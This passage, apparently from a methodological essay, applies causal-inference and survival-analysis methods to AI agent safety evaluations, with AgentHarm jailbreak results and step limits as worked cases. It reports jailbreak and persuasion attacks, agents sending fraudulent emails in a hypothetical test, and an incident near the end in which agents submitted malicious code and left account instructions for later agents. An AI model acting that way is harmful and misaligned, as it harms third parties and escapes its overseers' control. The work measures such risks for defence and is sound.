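|---|---|---|---|
| Always-reaching | Yes | Yes | Survive under either treatment |
| Newcomers | No | Yes | Survive only with the new treatment |
| Stopped by the attack | Yes | No | Survive only with the old treatment |
| Never-reaching | No | No | Die under either treatment |

*Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death* (Wang, Zhou and Richardson, 2016) credits James Robins with proposing in 1986 to estimate a treatment's effect among people who would survive with or without the treatment. Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin later named such groups principal strata. The treatment can't move anyone between strata, because a stratum describes how a person would respond in both cases. Comparing treated and untreated people within one stratum is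 therefore fair, as it is within one age group.

Episodes that reach the choice come from more than one stratum. Both conditions include tasks that reach the choice with or without the attack. The condition without the attack also includes tasks that the attack would stop, and the attacked condition also includes tasks that reach the choice only under attack. Comparing harm given a choice across the two conditions therefore means comparing different sets of tasks.

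Only the always-reaching group makes a choice in both conditions, so the evaluator has to measure the attack's effect on the choice there.

### Trimming the attacked episodes

If each task runs in only one condition, the log doesn't show which stratum the task belongs to, but the evaluator can still find a range for the effect. *A unified framework for bounding causal effects on the always-survivor and other populations* (Chen, Cui and Yang, 2024) traces this method of finding a range to Junni Zhang and Donald Rubin in 2003. In 2009 David Lee used a version of it to study how Job Corps, a US training programme, affected wages, which exist only for people with jobs.

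Lee's version assumes monotonicity, which for an agent test means that the attack never stops an episode that would otherwise have reached the choice. That removes the third row of the table. As *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* explains for a trial of remote care, everyone who survives without the treatment must then be an always-survivor, while the survivors with the treatment remain a mixture. For the email test, with 100 comparable tasks in each condition, the calculation has four steps:

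1. Without the attack, 30 tasks reach the choice. All 30 belong to the always-reaching group, and 12 end in harm, so the group's harm rate without the attack is 40%.
2. With the attack, 80 tasks reach the choice. The always-reaching group should again supply 30 of them, or 37.5%, and the other 50 are newcomers.
3. The agent sends 28 fraudulent emails in those 80 episodes. If all 28 came from newcomers, the always-reaching group's harm rate with the attack is 0%. If all 28 came from the always-reaching group, it is 28/30, or 93%.
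4. Subtracting 40% from both ends gives an effect between −40 and +53 points.

In general, let h be harm given a choice under attack, and let q be the always-reaching group's share of the attacked episodes that reach the choice. The group's harm rate under attack, A(attack), then satisfies

max(0, (h − (1 − q)) / q) ≤ A(attack) ≤ min(1, h / q)

The name "trimming" comes from the version for graded scores. The evaluator sorts the attacked episodes by score and trims all but the lowest-scoring share q to get the lower end, or all but the highest-scoring share q to get the upper end.

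Trimming gives a narrow range when the attack adds few newcomers, meaning episodes that reach the choice only under attack. Suppose 33 attacked episodes reached the choice, including three newcomers, and 18 of the 33 ended in harm. The newcomers could account for at most three of those 18, so between 15 and 18 of the other 30 episodes ended in harm, a rate of 50–60%. Without the attack, the rate for those 30 was 40%, so the attack would have raised it by 10 to 20 percentage points.

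An assumption about which group behaves worse can narrow the range of possible effects. Medical researchers often assume that patients who would survive under either treatment are at least as healthy as those who would survive under only one. An agent evaluator might assume that, under attack, always-reaching tasks end in harm at least as often as newcomers, since the agent starts on them even without an attack. The always-reaching tasks' harm rate under attack would then be at least the overall 35%, and the attack's effect would be between −5 and +53 percentage points.

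Wang and colleagues go from a range to a single value by using a recorded feature that predicts the stratum but has no other link to the outcome. Suppose the model refuses more often when the opening prompt contains the word "password". Among attacked episodes that reach the choice, the always-reaching group makes up 60% of those without the word and 20% of those with it, and the harm rates are 44% and 28%. If A is the harm rate of the always-reaching group under attack and N is that of the newcomers, then

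0.6A + 0.4N = 0.44 and 0.2A + 0.8N = 0.28

The solution is A = 60% and N = 20%. This assumes that A and N are the same with and without the word. They might differ, because if the word makes the model stricter, only milder tasks will get through without the attack. The evaluator would need to record each task's severity and compare only equally severe tasks.

### The range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The same method applies to the *AgentHarm* results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, if we treat every task that the judge didn't tag as a refusal as having reached the choice. The outcome is a score with partial credit instead of a yes or no:

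| | Public set | Private set |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted without the jailbreak | 39 of 264 | 35 of 132 |
| Tasks attempted with the jailbreak | 220 of 264 | 112 of 132 |
| Always-reaching share of the attempted jailbreak tasks | 18% | 31% |
| Always-reaching score without the jailbreak | 91.0% | 37.4% |
| Possible always-reaching score with the jailbreak | 0–100% | 38–100% |
| Jailbreak's effect on the always-reaching score | −91 to +9 points | +1 to +63 points |

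On the public set, the 220 jailbreak runs earned credit equal to about 180 complete tasks. The 181 newcomers could have earned all of it, so the published averages are consistent with any score from 0% to 100% on the always-reaching tasks. On the private set, the 112 runs earned credit equal to about 90 complete tasks. The 77 newcomers could have earned at most 77 of that, so the 35 always-reaching tasks must have earned at least 13, or 38% of their maximum.

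If monotonicity holds, the results on the private set imply that the jailbreak raised scores on tasks the agent already attempted. But the lower end of the range of possible effects is less than one point above zero, and the sampling error on 35 tasks is much larger. The conclusion would also fail if the judge had missed 21 refusals on the private set, because the range would again include large negative effects.

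The public set's range starts at −91 only if the always-reaching tasks score zero under the jailbreak and nearly all the newcomers score full marks, which would be an odd pattern. Anyone with the individual scores could rule out much of this range by averaging the lowest 39 of the 220. If that average were 40%, the range would start at −51. If we assume that always-reaching tasks score at least as well under the jailbreak as newcomers, the averages alone narrow the range to between −9 and +9 points. This fits the earlier explanation that Sonnet's public score fell because the mix of tasks changed.

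### When an attack causes refusals

Monotonicity clearly fails for another model in the same benchmark. Under the jailbreak, Claude 3 Haiku's refusals on the public set rose from 83.7% to 90.5%, so the number of tasks it attempted fell from 43 to 25. The jailbreak must have stopped at least 18 tasks that Haiku would otherwise have attempted. On the private set, the number fell from 37 to 32. (Yildirim's later tests found the same kind of increase in GPT-5 mini.)

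A model might recognise the wording of a jailbreak and refuse a task it would have accepted as a plain request. This could have happened on some of Sonnet's tasks, even though its refusals fell overall. In *Using Survival Information in Truncation by Death Problems Without the Monotonicity Assumption*, Yang and Ding (2018) raise the same concern about a prostate cancer trial. Patients on one drug combination lived longer on average, but both combinations were active treatments, so some patients may have done better on the other one.

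Without monotonicity, the evaluator no longer knows the size of the always-reaching group. Let p(attack) and p(no attack) be the shares of tasks that reach the choice. Chen, Cui and Yang give the limits as

max(0, p(attack) + p(no attack) − 1) ≤ always-reaching share ≤ the smaller of p(attack) and p(no attack)

The lower limit is the smallest possible overlap between the two sets, given the total number of tasks. In the email test, 30 of the 100 tasks reach the choice in one condition and 80 in the other, so at least 10 must reach it in both. On *AgentHarm*'s public set, Sonnet attempted 39 tasks without the jailbreak and 220 with it. The total, 259, is less than the 264 tasks in the set, so we can't tell from the published figures whether any task was attempted in both conditions. If none was, the always-reaching group is empty and there is no effect to estimate.

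On the private set, the two groups contain 35 and 112 of the 132 tasks, so they must share at least 15. If they share only 15, the effect on those tasks could be anywhere from −87 to +100 points, so the positive result depends entirely on assuming monotonicity.

For Haiku, an evaluator could assume the reverse, that the jailbreak only adds refusals. The 25 tasks attempted under the jailbreak would then be the always-reaching group, those attempted with or without it. Trimming the 43 tasks attempted without the jailbreak to 25 gives an effect between −32 and +34 points. The averages don't favor this assumption over a mixed effect, in which the jailbreak causes refusals on some tasks and prevents them on others.

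### Running the same task many times

An agent evaluator can run a task without the attack, then restore the mock office to its original state and run the same task with the attack, whereas a doctor can't reset a patient to try a second treatment.

If the agent always gives the same output for the same input, one run in each condition shows which stratum a task belongs to. Andriushchenko and colleagues came close to this in *AgentHarm*. They ran their main tests at temperature 0, a setting at which the model always picks the likeliest next token. Their logs should show which of the 39 public tasks Sonnet also attempted under the jailbreak. The average change in score on those tasks would be the effect in the always-reaching group, with no need for trimming or monotonicity. The published tables don't give results for individual tasks. (Commercial services can also return different answers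 to the same request at temperature 0, so a careful evaluator would repeat some of the runs.)

Agents in real use normally generate text with some randomness, so an agent may refuse a task in one run and accept it in the next. At temperature 1, Sonnet averaged 65.1% under the jailbreak, but 79.7% when only the best of five attempts at each task counted. Its results on some tasks must therefore have varied between attempts.

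Under these conditions a task doesn't belong to a stratum. It has a probability of reaching the choice with the attack and another without it. Here are two invented tasks:

| | Disguised fraud | Open fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the choice, no attack | 80% | 40% |
| Reaches the choice, attack | 100% | 50% |
| Harm given a choice, no attack | 30% | 40% |
| Harm given a choice, attack | 40% | 80% |
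| Change in harm given a choice | +10 points | +40 points |

To define an always-reaching group, the evaluator has to pair each run without the attack with an attacked run of the same task, and keep the pairs in which both reach the choice. For disguised fraud, that is always 80% of pairs, because every attacked run gets there. For open fraud, it depends on the pairing:

| How open-fraud runs are paired | Pairs in which both reach the choice | Effect in the always-reaching group |
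|---|---|---|
| Both reach it as often as possible | 40% | +20 points |
| Independently | 20% | +16 points |
| Both reach it as rarely as possible | 0% | +10 points |

The effect is an average of the two tasks' changes, weighted by how many pairs each task supplies. In the first row, for example, it is (0.8 × 10 + 0.4 × 40) / (0.8 + 0.4) = 20. (This assumes that the harm rates in the first table are the same however the runs are paired.)

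More runs would make the probabilities more precise but wouldn't show which row is right, because no run happens in both conditions. Pairing runs by using the same random numbers in both conditions wouldn't help much either. The attack changes the prompt, so the same numbers would lead to different words, and the pairing would reflect how the software works more than how the agent behaves.

Wang and colleagues describe the pairing with a number, ρ (rho), which is 0 if the two results are independent and 1 if they overlap as much as possible. With r(attack) and r(no attack) as the two probabilities of reaching the choice,

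ρ = [Pr(both reach) − r(attack) × r(no attack)] / [smaller of r(attack) and r(no attack) − r(attack) × r(no attack)]

They suggest that researchers may be willing to assume that ρ lies between 0 and 1, meaning that people who would survive under one treatment are at least as likely as other people to survive under the second. In the two-task example, this assumption narrows the range of possible effects to between +16 and +20 points. Yang and Ding similarly use a single number to describe how patients' two possible survival times are related, and report the range of effects as that number varies.

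Repeated runs also allow a simpler measure. For each task, the evaluator can estimate how much the attack changes harm among runs that reach the choice, then average these changes with weights fixed in advance. Equal weights give +25 points in the example. The result doesn't depend on any pairing, and it describes a known list of tasks. But each task's runs have to reach the choice often enough in both conditions. If only 1% of a task's runs without the attack reach the choice, the evaluator needs about 300 such runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one choice.

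Comparing a task only with itself removes differences between tasks but not differences between runs of the same task. Suppose that, without an attack, the agent notices the fraud in half the runs of one task and refuses in all of them. In the other half it doesn't notice, and it sends the email 60% of the time. An attack then prevents the refusals and changes nothing else. The runs in which the agent notices the fraud now also reach the send tool, and in those runs it sends the email 20% of the time. Harm given a choice falls from 60% to 40%, although the attack hasn't changed what the agent does in any run that would have reached the send tool anyway. An evaluator can avoid this by randomising at the choice point, so that both conditions continue from the same saved episode.

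### Is the always-reaching group worth measuring?

Dawid and Didelez (2012), in *Imagine a Can Opener*, compare using principal strata to being stranded with tinned tuna and solving the problem by imagining a can opener. They argue that a stratum is meaningful only if something measurable beforehand fully determines how a person would respond to each treatment, so it makes no sense to ask which stratum someone belongs to if people's responses are partly random.

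Only an agent with fixed outputs meets their condition. The two-task example supports their objection, since the effect ranged from +10 to +20 points depending on a pairing that no experiment can reveal. The blog post *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* reports her related point that part of the standard theory treats potential outcomes as fixed, while real-world outcomes are random.

Critics also question whether the result has practical use. Joffe (2011), in *Principal Stratification and Attribution Prohibition*, argues that when death prevents a measurement, the effect among always-survivors has little practical value by itself for judging an intervention. In a panel discussion, *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, the statistician Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen considered an HIV vaccine's effect on the amount of virus in people who would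 catch HIV with or without it. He said "You have no idea who those individuals are", either in the trial or in the next population.

Acting on an effect in a hidden group can harm everyone outside it. Kahan and colleagues imagine an asthma drug whose side effects make most patients stop taking it, but which helps the few who can tolerate it. A doctor can't identify those few in advance, so prescribing the drug would expose the other patients to its side effects. Similarly, a defence might make an email agent more careful in the always-reaching tasks while removing some of its refusals. The effect in those tasks would look good even if the agent sent more fraudulent emails overall.

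Judea Pearl, often counted among the method's critics, accepts this use of it. In *Principal Stratification* (2011), he writes that when death cuts off the outcome, people who would survive regardless of treatment can be a genuine focus of research. He objects to researchers who estimate an effect within a stratum because the framework provides one, without explaining why anybody would want to know it. Of the papers he had read that used the framework, he found only one that explained this.

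Gilbert, Hudgens and Wolfson (2011), in *Commentary on "Principal stratification – a goal or a tool?" by Judea Pearl*, argue that some effects of HIV vaccines after infection are of scientific interest. At a panel discussion, Devan Mehrotra said that his team had chosen such an effect in advance as the main target of a landmark trial, because the vaccine seemed more likely to help after infection than to prevent it. Comparing only how many people catch HIV would miss the benefit of such a vaccine.

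The objection that group membership is hidden is weaker for AI agents, because an evaluator can rerun each task and see how often the agent reaches the choice. But the results may not hold in deployment. Pearl notes that patients who follow instructions in a trial might not do so outside it. *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* (Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki, 2026) shows that the same kind of patient can be an always-survivor if under 60 but not if older. Similarly, a new model version, a different system prompt or a stricter filter could move an email task out of the always-reaching group.

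The usefulness of the effect in the always-reaching group depends on the decision being made. In the earlier split of the email test's results, only 3 of the 16 extra emails come from that group. A developer can learn from the group's 10-point increase that the attack changes what the agent does at the send tool, but can learn little about how much fraud the attack causes.

### Effects that don't depend on strata

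The simplest alternative is the total effect per attempt:

Pr(H(attack) = 1) − Pr(H(no attack) = 1)

In the email test, this difference is 28% − 12%, or +16 points. It covers every task and doesn't require assumptions about which episodes would have reached the choice. It does require comparable tasks in the two conditions and an outcome for every episode. It is the right measure of how much extra harm the attack causes, but it doesn't show whether the attack changed what the agent chose or only caused more episodes to reach the choice.

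An evaluator can split the total with arithmetic. With p for the share of tasks that reach the choice and h for harm given a choice,

total effect = [p(attack) − p(no attack)] × h(no attack) + p(attack) × [h(attack) − h(no attack)]

The first part is the change in how often the agent reaches a choice, which in the email test contributes 0.50 × 0.40 = +20 points. The second is the change in how often it does harm once it has a choice, which contributes 0.80 × (−0.05) = −4 points. This drop comes from the change in the mix of tasks, although it looks like an improvement in the agent's conduct.

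The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how unstable such a split can be:

| Change under the jailbreak | Public set | Private set |
|---|---|---|
| Harm score | +55.2 points | +56.9 points |
| Part from attempting more tasks | +62.4 points | +21.8 points |
| Part from a different average score on attempted tasks | −7.6 points | +36.7 points |

Credit earned by refused runs accounts for the small remainder. The total effect is almost the same on both sets, but each of its two parts differs between the sets by 40 points or more. A reader would conclude from the public results that the jailbreak only gets past refusals, and from the private results that it mostly makes the agent do more harm once it starts.

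Splitting the effect separately for each task is safer, because the mix of tasks can't change. In the two-task example, harm per attempt rises by 16 points for disguised fraud and 24 for open fraud, an average of 20. Of those 20 points, 5 come from the change in how often the agent reaches the harmful choice, and 15 come from the change in harm among the runs that reach it. This method doesn't account for any differences between runs of the same task.

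Political scientists call the two parts the extensive margin and the intensive margin. They face the same problem when, for example, learning that a conversation partner supports the other party makes some people leave the conversation and others friendlier. People who leave have no later friendliness to measure. The political scientist Tara Slough calls such outcomes "phantom counterfactuals". The agent's choice at the send tool is one of these in every episode that stops before it. The total effect avoids this problem because "no fraudulent email" still counts as an outcome when the agent refuses at the first prompt.

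### Dividing the attack into two parts

Another approach divides the attack instead of the tasks. The statistician Mats Stensrud and his colleagues developed separable effects for treatments that might work through two components, one affecting survival and the other affecting the outcome of interest. The researcher asks what would happen if patients received only one component.

Suppose the attack on the email agent has two pieces of text. The first, in the opening prompt, persuades the model not to refuse. The second appears only once the draft is finished, and claims that the customer has agreed to receive the email. An evaluator can test all four combinations on 100 tasks each:

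| Opening text | Text at the send tool | Reached the choice | Fraudulent email sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 30 | 12 |
| No | Yes | 30 | 15 |
| Yes | No | 80 | 20 |
| Yes | Yes | 80 | 28 |

The last two rows both include the opening text, and the agent sees the text at the send tool only after it has reached the choice. The same kinds of tasks reach the choice in both rows, so the comparison is fair. The text at the send tool raises harm given a choice by 10 points, from 25% to 35%. It also adds 10 points in the first two rows, from 40% to 50%.

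Stensrud calls this comparison a conditional separable effect because it covers only the cases that survive under a stated version of the first component. Gonçalves and colleagues list it as another suitable target when death cuts off the outcome. The evaluator can see which episodes belong to the group, since they are the ones that reach the choice with the opening text, whereas membership of the always-reaching group depends on what happens under both conditions.

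The four combinations can also be used to divide the total effect of 16 points between the two texts without comparing different groups of tasks. Adding the opening text first raises the number of fraudulent emails from 12 to 20, and then adding the text at the send tool raises it to 28, so each adds 8 points. If the text at the send tool comes first, it adds 3 points and the opening text adds 13. The order matters because the text at the send tool has more episodes to act on once the opening text has removed the refusals.

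The method assumes that the second text doesn't affect whether an episode reaches the choice. The evaluator can partly check this by comparing how many tasks reach the choice with and without the second text. If 80 tasks reached it with the opening text alone but 65 did with both, and the gap was too large to be chance, the assumption would be wrong. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* makes the same point in medicine, where an experiment that separates the components could test the assumptions behind separable effects, but no real experiment could falsify those needed to estimate effects in the always-survivor group.

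Many attacks are harder to divide. The *AgentHarm* jailbreak is one block of rules placed before the request, so the agent reads all of it before deciding whether to refuse. An evaluator could move some of the rules to a later message, but that would be a new attack, and its effect might differ from the original's.

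## How should harm be counted when an agent can stop at any step?

In the email test so far, each episode has had one choice point, which comes when the draft is finished. Suppose instead that the send tool works from the start and the agent can take up to 20 steps, so that every step is a choice point. At each step, the agent has a 2% chance of sending the fraudulent email, an 8% chance of refusing and ending the episode, and a 90% chance of doing something harmless and carrying on. An agent that refuses at step 5 has already made four harmless choices, so neither "reached the choice" nor "stopped early" describes the episode well.

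Survival analysis, the statistical study of how long something takes to happen, has terms for this. The hazard of harm at a step is the chance that an episode still running when the step begins will result in harm at that step. Censoring means the evaluator stops watching while harm is still possible. The cumulative incidence of harm is the share of all started episodes that have ended in harm by a given step.

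A step limit censors an episode, because an agent still working at step 20 might have sent a harmful email at step 21. A refusal is a competing event, meaning it rules out harm for the rest of the episode. Finishing the user's task would be another.

### Following 10,000 episodes

| Step | Running at the start | Harm | Refusal | Carry on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 200 | 800 | 9,000 |
| 2 | 9,000 | 180 | 720 | 8,100 |
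| 3 | 8,100 | 162 | 648 | 7,290 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 1,351 | 27 | 108 | 1,216 |
| All steps | | 1,757 | 7,027 | 1,216 |

The hazard stays at 2%, but the number of fraudulent emails per step falls from 200 to 27 because fewer episodes are still running. By step 20, 17.6% of episodes have ended in harm.

Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, gives the general formula. With e for the hazard of harm, g for the hazard of refusal and K for the number of steps,

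harm by step K = Σ eₜ × Π (1 − eⱼ − gⱼ)

where the sum runs over steps t from 1 to K and the product over all steps j before t. The product is the chance that the episode is still running when step t begins. If the hazards never change, this simplifies to

harm by step K = e / (e + g) × [1 − (1 − e − g)^K]

In the example, that is 0.20 × 0.878 = 0.176. The first factor is the share of episodes ending in harm among those that end in either harm or refusal within 20 steps, and the second is the share of all episodes that end in either one within that limit. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) splits its results the same way. In one setting, 76.8% of runs ended in a harmful action or a refusal, and 59.0% of those were harmful, so the harm rate over all runs was 45.3%. The other 23.2% ended in neither and count as harmless in the 45.3%.

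With no step limit, 20% of the email episodes would end in harm. A developer who wants to keep the rate at or below 10% could use the formula to set a limit, in this case six steps. Bouke warns that such a limit is only as reliable as the assumption that hazards are constant.

When every episode has the same limit, the cumulative incidence is the number of harmful episodes divided by the number started. The step-by-step calculation is useful when the limits differ. If half the episodes had a limit of 10 steps and half a limit of 20, that division would give 15.3%. The formula gives 17.6% again if we estimate each step's hazards from the episodes still running at that step. Statisticians call this method the Aalen–Johansen estimator.

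### What happens if refusals count as censored?

An evaluator might treat a refusal like a step limit, as a point where the view ends. The standard method for censored data, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, then multiplies the chances of getting through each step without harm. The result is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33.2%, almost twice the cumulative incidence. (Dropping the refused episodes altogether would give 1,757 out of 2,973, or 59%.)

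The 33.2% figure is how often the agent would do harm within 20 steps if it never refused and its hazard stayed at 2%, so it is the wrong rate for the deployed system.

It may be the wrong answer to the hypothetical question too, because it assumes that the refused episodes would have gone on like the others. An agent that refuses at step 5 may have noticed the fraud, and it would probably be less likely than others to send the email at step 6. But if the agent refuses mainly on tasks where it is close to doing harm, the refused episodes might have had a higher hazard. The result depends heavily on that unseen hazard:

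| Hazard per step after the agent would have refused | Harm within 20 steps without refusals |
|---|---|
| 0% | 17.6% |
| 1% | 25.9% |
| 2% | 33.2% |
| 4% | 45.1% |

All four rows use the same log. If we assume nothing about the refused episodes, the rate could be anywhere from 17.6% to 87.8%.

A refusal is a competing event only if it ends the episode. Bouke describes a test in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a misconfiguration kept the run going, and the model tried to give up seven more times. None of these attempts could end the run, so a log that records only how the run ended would miss them.

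### When the step limit ends most episodes

*SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, pairs harmful tasks with harmless counterparts. At high reasoning effort, GPT-6.1 Sol did almost no harm, but it hit the 40-step limit in 94.7% of runs on the harmful tasks and 74.7% on the harmless ones. In nearly all its unfinished runs, it repeated the same action on the same page at least three times in the last 15 steps. Claude Opus 5, also at high effort, ended 32.0% of harmful tasks and 34.4% of harmless ones without a valid action, usually because it wrote out its reasoning instead of acting.

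The researchers do not take the near-zero harm rates as evidence that these two set-ups are safer than the same models at low effort. That seems right, since both set-ups also fail often on harmless tasks. The harm rate within 40 steps is still correct, but it shows little about what the agents would do if they no longer got stuck in loops. A higher step limit might not help, because a looping agent could use up the extra steps too.

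Bouke's formula handles a step limit correctly only if the evaluator set the limit in advance, regardless of what the agent did. An agent that knows the limit may also behave differently. With two steps left, it might give up or take a risk it would otherwise have avoided. The estimated rate is still valid for that limit, but it may not hold for a longer one.

Few evaluations publish enough to make these calculations. Bouke audited 102 agent-safety evaluations from January 2025 to September 2026 and found that 79 did not separate running out of steps or time from failing. That count is approximate, because a second reader agreed with only about three quarters of the judgments on running out of steps. Only 26 evaluations recorded safe stopping as a full, separate outcome, and 90 did not say whether the agent knew its limit. The evaluations also used 17 different units, from a tool call to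 a minute, and a hazard per tool call can't be compared with a hazard per minute.

### Survival analyses of jailbreaks

When a jailbreak takes several attempts, time is naturally measured in attempts. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) used 176 *AgentHarm* prompts and let an automated attacker try up to ten plans on each, with up to ten turns per plan. They stopped testing each prompt at the first success and treated prompts on which all ten plans failed as censored. The attacker tried again after a refusal, so refusals are not a competing event here, and the results describe an attacker who keeps retrying.

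Talokar and colleagues score each agent by adding up the share of prompts jailbroken within one plan, within two, and so on up to ten. Suppose two agents are each jailbroken on half the prompts, one always on the first plan and the other always on the tenth. The first scores 5 and the second 0.5, although their final jailbreak rates are equal.

Talokar and colleagues also compared hazards between languages, prompt by prompt. For Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, the hazard per plan in Telugu was between 0.44 and 0.74 times the hazard in English. For Gemini 3 Flash, the hazard in Urdu was between 1.18 and 2.08 times the hazard in English. GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences. They attribute Qwen3-Next's lower hazards mainly to mistakes in using the tools in other languages. The agent often took the harmful steps but did not produce what the attacker wanted, so a lower hazard doesn't necessarily mean the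 agent resisted.

The hazard of a jailbreak can change quickly. *PsychJail* (2026) reports that a persuasion attack on Llama 3.1 8B had succeeded on 67.2% of 543 prompts by the first turn, 78.3% by the second and 79.7% by the third. Dividing each turn's new successes by the prompts still unbroken gives the hazards:

| Turn | Unbroken at the start | New successes | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 67.2% | 67% |
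| 2 | 32.8% | 11.1% | 34% |
| 3 | 21.7% | 1.5% | 7% |

If the hazard had stayed at 67%, the attack would have succeeded on about 96% of prompts by the third turn. The model may have become more resistant as the conversation went on, but the fall in hazard could also come from a change in the mix of remaining prompts. For example, if half of all prompts had a constant hazard of 20% per turn and the other half 1%, the average hazard among unbroken prompts would fall from 10.5% at the first turn to 3.4% at the tenth and 1.3% at the twentieth, because the easy prompts drop out first.

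Other studies model only one kind of event. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran 84,540 episodes in which an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) measures how many rounds of pressure, up to eight, a model withstands before it gives a wrong answer. With no competing event, Kaplan–Meier and the cumulative incidence give the same result. An evaluator who uses Kaplan–Meier for a harm test with refusals will get a figure like the 33.2% above.

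### How many samples until an unsafe answer?

Some unsafe answers are so rare that an evaluator may never see one. If each answer to a prompt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe, ten samples will contain no unsafe answers 99% of the time, and the result is then censored by the sampling budget.

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, 2025) predict a minimum number of samples needed to get the first unsafe answer to each new prompt. The minimum holds with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In the 1-in-1,000 example, the ideal minimum is 106, because the first 105 answers are all safe 90% of the time.

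The method first trains a model to predict these minimums from the prompt, then corrects the predictions on a separate set of prompts. For each prompt in that set, a random draw decides in advance whether to sample up to a set number of answers or none. The method then uses inverse probability weighting to choose the highest set of minimums for which the weighted share of prompts with an unsafe answer before their minimum is at most 10%.

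The evaluator may set each prompt's sampling limit based on the prompt, but not on the answers. If the evaluator stopped sampling a prompt because its answers were starting to look dangerous, the 90% guarantee would fail. As long as the limit follows this rule, successive answers to a prompt can depend on each other in any way, so the method also covers attackers who adapt their approach.

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on 99,442 sentence openings that a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, had to complete. They generated about 30 million answers and used an automatic classifier to label toxic ones. The method stayed close to its 90% target at every budget, while a simpler way of setting the limits missed the target when the budget was small. But the 90% is an average over all prompts, and it may not hold among those with the highest predicted minimums, which an evaluator would most like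 to declare safe. Any mistakes by the classifier also affect the 90% figure.

### Does the hazard change during a task?

The 33.2% figure is based on the assumption of a constant hazard, and extending a 20-step result to 40 steps also requires an assumption about later hazards. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, examines what different kinds of data can show about these assumptions. The event studied is task failure rather than harm, but the statistical problem is the same.

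Evaluators often plot an agent's success rate against the time people need for each task. Zhao proves that these curves can't establish that an agent's hazard of failing falls as a task goes on, though some analysts have drawn that conclusion from them. As with the easy and hard prompts, a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards can produce the same curve as hazards that fall within each task. Even hazards that rise within tasks can produce it.

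Running each task more than once supplies some of the missing information. Suppose an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks. If the tasks are equally hard, two independent runs of a task will both succeed 25% of the time. If the agent always completes the same half of the tasks and never completes the rest, both runs will succeed 50% of the time. The agreement between runs shows how much the tasks differ in difficulty.

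Let S(t) be the success rate on tasks of length t, and let k describe the hazard, with k = 1 for constant, above 1 for rising and below 1 for falling. In Zhao's model,

Pr(two runs both succeed) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a task as to succeed once at a task twice as long. Applying this test to two sets of published results from the evaluation group METR gave no evidence of a falling hazard. For each of the five strongest models in the older set, the results suggested a rising hazard.

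That reading also assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short task. Checking this usually requires results recorded at a fixed step, not only at the end of each task. Zhao tested it with chains of simple arithmetic, running each of 100 chains eight times at each of two lengths. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when it had 48. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain had 96 steps than when it had 48.

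The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the difference for Qwen3-8B and about half for gpt-oss-20b. The experiments measured errors in chains of calculations, not harmful acts in agent tasks, where the effect may differ in size. But they show that a hazard measured in a short test may not apply even to the first steps of a longer one.

Zhao also shows that dropping tasks because of their results, such as those that every model or no model completes, can inflate the estimate of 1/k. In a worked example with a constant hazard, 1/k should be 1 but comes out at 1.69 after the filter, which looks like a falling hazard. In simulations based on METR's tasks, the filter raised the estimate by 0.15 to 0.32, while the error without it was about 0.02 at most. The filter tends to remove tasks on which repeated runs agree, so the remaining tasks look more alike than the tasks in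 the full set are.

### Halts because of what the agent did

Evaluators sometimes halt a run because the agent is about to do something dangerous. Suppose staff watch the email test and halt half of the episodes that are about to end in harm. Each step then has a 1% chance of harm, a 1% chance of a halt and an 8% chance of refusal. Harm occurs in 8.8% of episodes. Treating the halts as censored raises this only to 9.4%, although the rate would be 17.6% if staff did not intervene. The correction fails because it is valid only if the halted episodes were no more dangerous than the others. If the same staff would also watch the deployed system, 8.8% is the right rate, and the halts are competing events.

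AISI's *Incident Report* describes a real halt of this kind on 28 July 2026. The institute was running a hacking challenge with open internet access when its staff found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a public software project. They terminated all runs within an hour of the alert. Agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

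The announcement doesn't identify which runs the halt cut short, so these counts can't be corrected for it and give only a lower limit on how many runs would have led to such action without the halt. Halting one run could also have changed what happened in another, because one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

When an outside rule turns down one action but lets the agent try again, a log of earlier runs without the rule contains no record of the second try. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, asked how much such a log can still show. They started from 7,200 episodes in which nothing had intervened and worked out where each of two rules would first have acted, which was in 14% of episodes for rule 1 and 41% for rule 2. Episodes that a rule would not have touched keep their recorded outcome. For the others,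 the researchers restored a saved copy of the episode from just before the rule acted, and let the agent continue from there with the rule in force. They fixed their predictions before looking at live runs:

| Harm rate | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Range from the log alone | 24.4–34.5% | 10.0–45.1% |
| Treating the first intervention as the end | 24.4% | 10.0% |
| Resuming the saved runs | 27.9% | 15.8% |
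| Live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |

Treating the first intervention as the end of the episode gives the bottom of each range, because it assumes no agent would do harm on a later try. The resumed runs came within one percentage point of the live rates. Under a limit of 25% harm, they also led to the same decisions as the live runs, which the log alone could not do. Once the log was available, they needed 15% of the agent calls used to test both rules live.

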